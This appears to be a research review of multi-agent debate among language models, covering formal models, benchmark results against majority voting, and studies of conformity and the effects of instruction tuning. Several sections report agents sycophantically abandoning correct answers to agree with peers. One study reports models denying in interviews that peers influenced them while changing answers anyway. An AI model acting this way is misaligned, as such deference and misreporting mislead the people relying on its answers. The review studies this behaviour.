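Yongqiang Chen and colleagues study the quality of what agents tell one another in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. In their model, two debaters disagree about a yes-or-no question and a judge decides. The judge has the debaters' first answers and reasoning, X₀, and then reads their messages, M. R(X₀) is the error rate of an ideal judge who uses only X₀, and R(X₀, M) is the error rate of one who also uses M. The effect of the messages depends on the debaters' goals.

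Competitive debaters each care only about getting the judge to take their side. The judge's error rate in the worst equilibrium is then exactly R(X₀), the same as without the debate (Proposition 2.4). The judge is free to ignore the messages, so the debate can't raise the error rate. It doesn't lower the rate in the worst equilibrium either, because one possible equilibrium is "babbling", in which the messages have no connection with the truth and neither debater has a reason to become more informative.

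This argument depends on messages being "cheap talk", which debaters can send freely and nobody can check. *Verification Required* (2026) explains that theory often predicts the opposite when evidence is easy to provide and verify. Silence then looks suspicious, and the truth gradually comes out. Many debates between language models concern maths, where a judge can check each step. Checking can partly replace goodwill, because if only the correct side can produce a proof that works, a debater on that side who cares only about winning will still produce it.

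People don't always behave as equilibrium theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than their incentives would suggest, and others in which receivers trusted messages too much. Language models that learned from human text might do either.

In the second case, the debaters want to agree. Chen and colleagues model this as a filter that removes everything the two disagree on. By Proposition 2.6, an ideal judge does no better with the filtered messages than with the full ones, and does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict. This is true because an ideal judge can ignore whatever is unhelpful.

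It is less clear which real debates work like this. Chen and colleagues put Du and colleagues' procedure in this category, but the program that runs that procedure passes on every reply in full and does not reward agents for agreeing. Any filtering would have to come from the models' own agreeableness. The proposition is best read as describing what a debate loses when agreeableness leads agents to drop a useful objection.

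In the third case, collaborative debaters try to make their messages as informative as possible about the right answer. According to Proposition 2.8, the error rate is then at most R(X₀), and strictly lower if the messages contain any new information. The second part is wrong as stated, because information reduces errors only if it sometimes changes the verdict. Imagine a judge who is 90% sure that the answer is yes. A message lowers this to 80% a third of the time and raises it to 95% otherwise. The judge learns something from the message but answers yes either way, so is still wrong 10% of the time.

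Chen and colleagues combine the three results into a ranking: collaborative debate has the lowest error rate, or ties for it, followed by consensus-seeking debate and then competition. But their definitions score competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. If all three face the same standard, the ranking changes:

- **Worst equilibrium for all three.** Consensus-seeking debate is now no better than competition. The debaters can always agree to back whatever the first of them originally said, which tells the judge nothing new. Collaborative debate can still be better, but only because its definition rewards debaters directly for being informative.
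- **Best equilibrium for all three.** Competition can sometimes do as well as collaboration. Suppose each debater has privately seen one of two tossed coins, and the question is whether the coins match. One debater wins if the judge says yes, the other if the judge says no, and the judge simply compares their reports. Neither can gain by lying, because the coin it has not seen is equally likely to be heads or tails. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the judge is always right.

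The model makes the simplifying assumption that each message carries its own separate weight of evidence. The coin example breaks this assumption because neither report is informative without the other. The example also works only because neither debater knows the answer. If one of them knew it and the judge could not check anything, even the best competitive equilibrium would be useless. That debater could send the same messages whether the answer was yes or no, so its chance of winning could not depend on the truth.

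The step from consensus to collaboration has another gap, because the proof compares the full and filtered versions of a single set of messages. In practice, debaters with different aims would write different messages, and some trying to reach agreement might explain themselves more fully than the proof allows.

### How far theory can go

The formal models provide their strongest evidence against the claim that cooperation is enough for debate to help. Agents can share everything and listen to everyone and still gain nothing, or even become less accurate. The models also show that cooperation is not logically necessary, because a self-interested agent with good judgement can learn from what its peers have written.

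The last two of the four main formal models are in tension. Liu and colleagues assume that agents supply useful reasoning and study how well they judge it, while Chen and colleagues assume an ideal judge and study whether any agent will supply useful reasoning. Debate among off-the-shelf language models probably fits Liu and colleagues' assumptions better, since the prompt asks each agent for its reasoning and no agent gains by misleading the others. If so, these debates are more likely to be limited by poor judgement than by unwillingness to cooperate. Still, instruction tuning may be what makes a model ready to explain itself honestly when asked, and none of the four formal models includes that effect.

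The theory's predictions also depend on whether a given language model judges its peers' solutions more accurately than it answers questions itself, and on whether its errors resemble those of its copies. Only measurements on real models can establish either.

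## Benchmark tests of models not trained for debate

In the largest benchmark comparisons, debate among off-the-shelf models tends to be more accurate than a single direct answer but less accurate than a majority vote that uses about as much computing. If these models already had what debate requires, debate should be more accurate than the vote. Debates between different models have had better results, but none of the studies below compared them with a vote among the same mix of models.

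### Five debate systems on nine benchmarks

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five published debate systems on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and programming. They used four released models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

One of the five systems is Du and colleagues' procedure. Among the other four, Exchange-of-Thought adds confidence ratings to the answers, and ChatEval gives the agents different roles. In Multi-Persona, a "devil" has to oppose whatever an "angel" says, and a judge decides between them. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits a team of experts for each question.

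Each debate used about six model calls. Zhang and colleagues compared the debates with a direct answer from one agent, with a "chain-of-thought" answer, for which the prompt tells the agent to think step by step, and with a majority vote among several chain-of-thought answers. They left the vote out of the programming tests, where many different programs can be correct. These are the other results for GPT-4o-mini, in percent:

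| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Vote | Du and colleagues' debate | Best of the five debate systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| AGIEval (exams for people) | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
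| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.9 |

The vote beat every debate system on five of these seven benchmarks. No debate system significantly beat a single chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding agents or rounds rarely helped, while the vote kept improving as it used more tokens.

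The paper's table shows that, with GPT-4o-mini, Du and colleagues' procedure beat chain of thought on both maths benchmarks and tied with it on MMLU-Pro, although the text says it lost on all nine benchmarks.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to debate because the vote includes an instruction to think step by step, which Du and colleagues' procedure and ChatEval lack. On MMLU, that instruction alone raised a single agent's score by 15 points, so it could easily account for the seven points by which Du and colleagues' procedure trailed the vote. The debates improved when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction. Its absence can't fully explain debate's weaker results, though, because Exchange-of-Thought already includes it and scored only 67.9% on MMLU.

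*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a 2025 study in the blog posts of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reaches the same conclusion. But its figures for GPT-4o-mini are almost all identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, down to the standard deviations. The two publications evidently describe the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

The ICLR version includes full results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the vote scored highest on only four of the seven benchmarks. On MATH it scored 30.0%, ten points below a single chain-of-thought answer, perhaps because agents wrote the same answer in different ways and split the vote. Formatting was a bigger problem for AgentVerse. Its debates break down when an agent doesn't follow a strict format, and it solved 5.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 70.4% for one agent answering directly.

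### A vote on the first answers

Choi and colleagues, whose urn model predicts that debate brings no average gain, also tested debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Depending on the version of debate, the agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. The vote counted only the answers that the agents gave before any discussion, so it took much less computation than the debates. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

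| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each agent reads some answers, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

For Qwen, the gap between the vote and the best debate comes entirely from two maths benchmarks. On simple arithmetic, a single agent was right 81.4% of the time and the vote 99.0%. After two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers, the group was right 76.0% of the time, and after three rounds 67.0%. On the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate averaged 1.3 points higher than the vote. Voting had a broader advantage for Llama, where it beat the two-round debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

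Choi and colleagues found that the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. The group therefore most likely got worse at arithmetic because its agents began to make the same mistakes, leaving fewer that a final vote could correct.

Two variants made the agents more conformist. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each variant raised Qwen's two-round average from about 73% to 76%, almost as high as the vote without discussion.

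A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave similar results. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. A single agent scored 75.7%, although the much smaller 7B model scored 87.1% alone. Something other than mathematical ability, possibly unreadable answers, probably lowered the larger model's single-agent score and so exaggerated the gains from voting and debate.

The rule for reaching a final decision also affects results. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared several such rules and found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Because the votes took place after discussion, these findings do not show what the discussion contributed. They suggest that some debate systems may do badly because of how they combine the final answers.

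### Mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so Zhang and colleagues ran debates in which each reply came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. With this mix, Du and colleagues' procedure averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama debated itself. The mixed debate beat both single-model debates on four benchmarks. The gain came mainly from questions that only one of the two models had got right when debating itself.

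The 6.4% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report for the mixed debate is relative to the average of the two single-model debates. Compared with the better of the two, the gain is 2.4 points. A single chain-of-thought answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate, using about a sixth of the calls. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averages 80.4% and the mixed debate averages 80.0%.

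The ICLR Blogposts study tested every three-agent combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 68.3% and three of Llama scored 69.5%, but two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Llama scored 77.4%. A weak partner could also lower the score considerably. On MMLU, one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas scored 88.2%, and replacing one Llama with Claude Haiku, which scored only 55.1% when debating copies of itself, cut this to 71.9%.

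Mixing models changes the knowledge available to the group without making any member more cooperative. These gains therefore suggest that at least some debates among copies of one model fail because the copies' knowledge overlaps too much. A vote among the same mix of models, without debate, would show how much of the gain depends on discussion.

### A task on which debate helped

The clearest positive result also comes from pairing different models. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" to whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable in the story's country. The prompt included the relevant social rule.

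Seven instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, formed 21 pairs. The two models in a pair answered separately, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided.

Ki and colleagues report that both debaters beat their single-answer scores in 19 of the 21 pairs. The debaters' average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. These averages are for the debaters' own final answers, before the judge's decision, so the judge's greater ability cannot explain the gain. With the judge's decisions included, accuracy averaged 76.3%, below the 79.2% that the judge scored alone. In one pair, Yi-1.5's accuracy fell sharply, from 70.7% to 54.8%, when it debated Aya-23.

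Majority vote is a weak baseline for debate when there are only two agents. If they disagree, the tie has to be broken at random, so the vote's expected accuracy is just the average of the two agents' accuracies. A vote among all seven models would be a harder test, but Ki and colleagues did not run one.

The study compared debate with self-reflection, in which a model comments on its own answer before giving a final one. Both debaters beat their self-reflection scores in only 9 of the 21 pairs, although debate was ahead on average (71.7% against 68.9%). Two rounds of self-reflection, which take about as long as a debate, brought Llama-3 to 67.8% and Gemma-2 to 74.2%. When the two models debated each other instead, Llama-3 scored lower (66.5%) and Gemma-2 scored higher (76.7%).

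Another of their measures probably overstates how much debate helps. Both models were right on 29.5% of the stories in their first answers and 63.7% in their final answers. The first answers differed 56% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most 57.5%. The same models scored 67.0% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. The debate's opening prompt also asked for a short explanation, which seems to have lowered accuracy, so part of the later rise may only reverse that drop.

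### What a null result leaves open

When debate fails to beat a vote, the models may be collaborating badly. They may also share the same errors, or the vote may already be so accurate that debate has little room to improve on it. Only bad collaboration would support the critics' case for training models to debate, and a final score is not enough to tell it apart from the other two explanations.

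Some benchmarks left debate little room to improve scores. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.2% alone, 86.7% with a vote, and between 86.0% and 86.7% with debate. Zhang and colleagues argue that most questions in current benchmarks depend on a single piece of knowledge, so discussion adds little.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could improve by using the answer key to freeze each agent's answer once it was right. This way, Qwen's five-round debates averaged 82.9%, six points above the vote. The true room for improvement is probably smaller, because even an agent that was guessing would score higher if it had several tries and kept the right answer whenever it hit one.

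The mixed-model debates are the best evidence that the models share errors. When both models had got a question wrong in single-model debates, the mixed debate usually ended in a wrong answer too.

Neither explanation accounts for Qwen's arithmetic results. The opening vote was right 99% of the time, so the correct answer was nearly always available, but after three rounds the agents were right only 67% of the time. They evidently did respond to one another, which suggests poor judgement or agreeableness more than an unwillingness to engage. Still, Choi and colleagues did not have agents revise alone, so a second attempt or a longer prompt may have confused a small model.

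The ICLR Blogposts study makes a similar critique to *ACC-Collab*. It suggests that models prefer some answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, that using them in debate without further training "may be sub-optimal", and that fine-tuning could teach them to debate. This is plausible, but the study trained no models, so it did not test whether fine-tuning would help.

Its counts of answers that debate corrected or spoiled are also hard to interpret, because they compare each debate's final answer with a separate direct answer rather than with the debaters' first answers. A model that answers the same question differently on two occasions can therefore appear to have changed its answer during debate.

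### The missing test on base checkpoints

All of these benchmark studies used instruction-tuned models. Ki and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that preference or reward training made models more accurate on this task. They confirmed this with OLMo, which scored 49.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 54.5% after preference training. But OLMo answered alone in both cases, and a model that has had supervised fine-tuning is no longer a base model.

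None of the studies compared the accuracy of debate between base checkpoints with that of a vote, including Du and colleagues' debates with a base Llama model and the *RedDebate* experiment. The most direct test of whether debate needs instruction tuning is therefore missing. Disappointing scores from tuned models are no substitute, because base checkpoints might do better or worse.

### Newer models and training for teamwork

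Some 2026 results are more favourable to debate. Li and colleagues analysed debates that included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Discussion raised the majority's accuracy by eight percentage points over the opening vote, though it also used more model calls. Formatting problems can inflate such gains, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Parmar and colleagues' tests.

Developers have also begun to run models in much larger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided up the work, and 999 helpers claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. The agents used an early version of a model now available to all users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

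In an earlier project to prove the same theorem, the agents at first lost track of the work and "stopped collaborating effectively". Anthropic solved this by moving them to a platform that showed which statements were ready to prove. The problem was therefore largely a lack of shared information rather than a failure to cooperate. The later team managed without the platform, but it had a newer model, a shared database and 47 proved lemmas from the first project, so it is unclear how much the model had improved at teamwork. The task also differs from debate because the agents worked on separate pieces and a program checked each proof.

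Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs. They currently struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals, and Anthropic considers it crucial that they learn to coordinate. Du and colleagues' procedure is fairly close to tool use, because each agent receives text and returns an answer. The difficulty with treating other agents as peers may therefore matter less in debate than in longer projects.

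Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes a way to train small models to work together for about $50. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B hold different numbers between 1 and 99 and must exchange them until one copy can submit the full list in order. They share a reward for success, minus a penalty for the text they generate. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, reports that the untrained team succeeded on 37.5% of problems with eight tries at each, while the trained team succeeded on 82.3% with one try and less than a tenth of the tokens.

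So a released model can lack a teamwork skill that it can then learn through training. Debate may not need that skill, because every agent in a debate sees the whole question, while no agent in the number task could succeed without the others' information.

Training of this kind makes "off-the-shelf" a less informative label. Researchers did not train an off-the-shelf model for debate, but its developer may have trained it to work with other agents before release. If a model with this training did well in debate, its success would not show that debate works without collaborative training, and would fit Estornell and colleagues' view that these systems rely on behaviour already trained into their models. If it still lost to a vote, a lack of such training would be a weaker explanation than it is for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can look for the training's effect in open models by comparing checkpoints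 from before and after it, but with closed models they depend on what the developer discloses.

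## How models behave in debate transcripts

Agents' answers from round to round reveal more about their disposition than a final score does. In 2023 Du and colleagues observed that their agents almost always ended up agreeing and were relatively "agreeable". They suggested that instruction tuning or human feedback might be the cause, but did not test this at the time. In a later informal attempt to repeat one of their experiments, where agents write and revise biographies of scientists, the agents mostly copied each other.

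Researchers have since measured how often agents change their answers and in which direction. Off-the-shelf models clearly conform, some of them heavily. The cause is less clear, and a direct comparison of base checkpoints with instruction-tuned models suggests that tuning makes them conform less.

### Right answers lost in debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tests groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The agents answered alone, then debated for two rounds, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The researchers repeated this five times. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model alone (74.8% on CommonsenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K), and Mistral was by far the weakest (41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%). The table gives the percentage accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after debate.

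| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
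| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The standard errors range from about one to four points, so many of the changes could be due to chance, but the largest drops are too large for chance to explain.

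A weak partner could lower a group's accuracy considerably. Three Llamas lost three to four points on each benchmark, while two Llamas and a Mistral lost seven to eight. Two GPTs and a Mistral lost at most 2.2 points. Sometimes the other agents adopted the stronger agent's answers, as when one GPT and two Llamas rose to 92.8% on GSM8K, almost the score of GPT alone. But one GPT and two Mistrals got worse on all three benchmarks, possibly because Mistral was less able to recognise a good solution.

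The results also depended on the type of question. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA but rose in six of the ten on GSM8K, where an agent can check a peer's working line by line.

The researchers also counted how often individual agents changed their answers. In nearly every group they charted, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, and strong agents gave up correct answers to weaker peers more often than weak agents learned from strong ones. A strong agent starts with more right answers than wrong ones, so these counts alone do not show that bad arguments persuaded it more easily than good ones.

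In one published transcript, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered that a concert hall can also serve as a theatre. After reading two Llama agents' responses, it still called this "a strong candidate" but switched to "university building" and credited another agent's broader view, which looks like deference.

In the other, the model had correctly worked out that rolling more than 3 on a die (50%) is 25 points more likely than rolling two even numbers in a row (25%). After reading its peers' responses, it gave the second even roll a chance of 2 in 6, as if the first roll had used up one of the even numbers, and changed its answer to 33.33%. That looks more like a failure to spot bad reasoning.

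### Measures of agreement

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They use three measures:

- **Disagreement collapse rate.** Among debates that open with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, this is the share that do not end with every agent giving the right answer.
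- **Negative agreement rate.** This is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- **Sycophancy score.** GPT-5-mini reads the exchange and rates an agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo).

In debates between two Qwen3-32B agents, two Llama-3.3-70B agents or one of each, the collapse rate was 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA and 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Groups of three had lower rates, at 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA and 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro. The CommonsenseQA rates for pairs are well above the 50% expected if two agents disagreed, one was right, and they then settled on either answer at random. The measure also counts debates in which the correct agent held firm and its partner never gave way, so a high rate can partly reflect a lack of agreeableness.

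Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.902 between the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score across their CommonsenseQA debates. They conclude that when agents abandon right answers, they tend to be echoing others. But the correlation partly follows from how sycophancy is defined. GPT-5-mini's instructions describe it as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning, so an agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer is likely to score highly on both measures.

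*The Cost of Consensus* shows more clearly whether conformity and lost answers occur together. Ten copies of a model debated hard maths problems (GSM-Hard) and hard exam questions (MMLU-Hard) for three rounds. The last column shows how often an agent adopted the most common answer among its peers in the previous round.

| Benchmark and model | Corruption rate | Correction rate | Adopted the most common answer |
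|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 26.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 85.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 70.2% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 80.5% |

On the maths problems, Ministral conformed least and lost by far the most right answers. Its agents also agreed with one another less after debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%), whereas agreeable agents would have converged. The extra text in the prompt seems to have distracted them. Qwen conformed most on both benchmarks, yet its correction rate was higher than its corruption rate.

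Qwen still did no better with its peers' replies than without them. Its teams scored 58.8% on GSM-Hard after debate, 61.0% after revising alone, and 63.2% when the researchers replaced the peers' replies with solutions to unrelated problems. The researchers caution that those solutions may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

Polite language is also a poor guide to whether an agent has changed its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. Agents declared strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet agents ended with the option they had first chosen in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

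Two of the models were open enough for Qian to read the probabilities behind their answers. The probability of the chosen option hardly changed after a peer objected. However, one of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, lowered its agreement with its own earlier reasoning from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. These debates were about opinion questions, which have no right answers, so they do not show whether the agents should have changed their answers. The same models might change their answers more readily on a maths problem.

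### Too agreeable, or unable to judge?

These findings fit the argument that debate needs models to comply with instructions, and that instruction tuning makes them do so. A tuned model follows the debate procedure because a user's message asks it to.

The same training may make errors harder to correct. Models are usually prompted for "an updated answer", which a compliant model could easily treat as a request to change its answer. If human feedback also rewarded agreement, the model may have learned to agree with whatever view appears in the prompt. Off-the-shelf models would then be cooperative enough to hold a debate but would agree too readily to benefit from it.

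There is some evidence that the wording of a request affects how often agents change their answers, even without peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents changed 8.8% of their answers to a set of hard science questions when asked to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

The rival explanation is that models change their answers because they cannot tell good reasons from bad. Such a model would be easy to mislead even if it had no tendency to please anyone. The two explanations predict different things:

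- An agreeable model should give way when it sees only its peers' answers, since it does not need a reason.
- A poor judge should be more likely to change when it also sees reasoning, but about as likely to follow a bad argument as a good one.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* comes closest to testing both predictions, using MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 3,277 GPT-4o answers that stayed the same when agents reconsidered alone, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when agents saw their peers' answers without any reasoning. Of these changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. No argument can have persuaded these agents, but they were not necessarily just being agreeable. An unsure agent has good reason to give weight to the answers of several equally able peers.

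A further 487 answers changed only when the agents could also read the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were corruptions, so reading the reasoning did slightly more harm than good among these more resistant agents.

The researchers then compared how often agents adopted a right answer when one was available with how often they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, the rates were 33.1% and 24.4%. When they also saw the reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents favoured right answers somewhat, but reading the reasoning raised both rates by about the same amount. It made them more likely to change their answers but no better at choosing when to, as we would expect if their judgement were poor. In the final vote, full debate corrected 107 answers that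 were wrong when agents revised alone, but it also lost 107 that had been right.

In another experiment, the researchers showed three models a single peer that supported a wrong answer, and varied what the peer wrote. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. GPT-4o's rates are higher than they would be in ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which it had already seemed easy to mislead.

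| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o usually adopted a peer's answer even when it came without reasoning, and adding empty text made it more likely to do so. DeepSeek was less likely to follow a peer that offered only empty text, so it could apparently distinguish padding from argument. Plausible but wrong reasoning was the most effective at changing all three models' answers. These results suggest that GPT-4o was largely deferring to its peer, while the other two had more trouble judging arguments. A fuller test would include sound arguments for right answers. A model that followed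 sound and unsound arguments equally often would be a poor judge, but one that followed sound arguments far more often may have been misled only because the wrong argument was convincing.

Differences between strong and weak models also suggest that agents use judgement in debates. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents solved logic puzzles by working out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. Agents in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, agents in it recovered 34.4% of the time if they were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% if they were GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% if they were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. Both Gemini models are assistants from the same developer, so the gap between them more likely comes from reasoning ability than from whether they were tuned, although their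 tuning may have differed in ways that affect agreement.

Those debates also produced some of the largest recorded gains for models without debate training. The group completely solved 69.3% of four-character puzzles, up from 17.3%, and 36.0% of eight-character puzzles, up from 3.3%. GPT-5 broke tied votes, which may have helped the group, but tie-breaking cannot explain why the agents' own accuracy on the four-character puzzles rose from 35.3% to 77.1%. The study had no condition in which agents revised alone, so some of the gain may come from going through the puzzle again one character at a time. Even so, agreeableness evidently does not prevent off-the-shelf models from correcting many errors when they can check each step.

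### Before and after instruction tuning

The reason an agent gives in a transcript for changing its answer may not be what caused the change. Asking the model afterwards does not reliably reveal the cause either. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), researchers asked Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B in interviews whether other agents had influenced them. In some replies, the model denied any influence but changed its answer anyway.

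A transcript from a tuned model also cannot show how tuning changed the model's behavior. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes conformity largely to training on human feedback, but all three of its models are instruct versions, so it has no untuned model for comparison.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model first answered MMLU questions alone, and the researchers kept the questions it got right. For each of these, the model then read a scripted dialogue in which up to nine participants all gave the same wrong answer, and answered again.

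The tuned version conformed less than the base version in all four families. The difference was large for Llama and Gemma and small for Mistral and Qwen, whose base versions conformed little. In a separate test, a user stated a false belief before asking a trivia question. The base version of Llama-3-8B went along with it 63.2% of the time and the tuned version 25.2%. Some of that gap may reflect the base version being worse at trivia, because the rates of correct and sycophantic answers add up to exactly 100% for each version, which suggests that ordinary mistakes were counted as sycophantic.

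This is the opposite of what Du and colleagues suspected. Conformity may start with text prediction, since a model that has just read "I choose B" six times has a strong pattern to continue. Two other results from Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. The tuned Llama model was much less affected when the participants gave a variety of wrong answers, and models conformed less when one sentence summarising the majority's choice replaced the repeated lines. Models were also more likely to conform on questions where they had been less confident when answering alone, which suggests that uncertainty contributes to conformity.

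Unlike in a debate, the participants in the scripted dialogue gave no reasons, and the model had only one turn and did not see its own earlier answer. Instruction tuning could therefore make a model better at resisting repeated answers and still make it too ready to accept a mistaken argument that is polite and detailed. If the result does carry over to debate, tuning would help both by getting models to follow the procedure and by making them less likely to copy the majority. In that case, the agreeableness seen in tuned models would come from their base checkpoints, and tuning would have reduced it.

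## Experiments that change the debaters' instructions and incentives

A transcript can show that agents conform, but not whether the debate would have gone better if they had conformed less. To test that, researchers have to change how cooperative the agents are. The easiest way is to reword their instructions. A more drastic way is to train the debaters to beat each other, which should make debate fail if it depends on cooperation.

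Multi-agent debate doesn't always depend on language models already being cooperative. Debate can still be useful when debaters are rewarded only for winning, provided a competent judge decides the outcome and the rules limit the tactics debaters can use.

### Telling agents to hold firm or to agree

Du and colleagues tried two wordings of the message that passes on the other agents' answers. In one, they asked for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents", and in the other, they told the agent to use those opinions "as additional advice". With the second wording, agents trusted their own answers more. Debates took longer to settle but ended with better answers, so Du and colleagues concluded that it helps to make agents more "stubborn". The evidence is weak because the two prompts differ by only a few words, and neither includes an instruction to keep an answer when other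 agents disagree.

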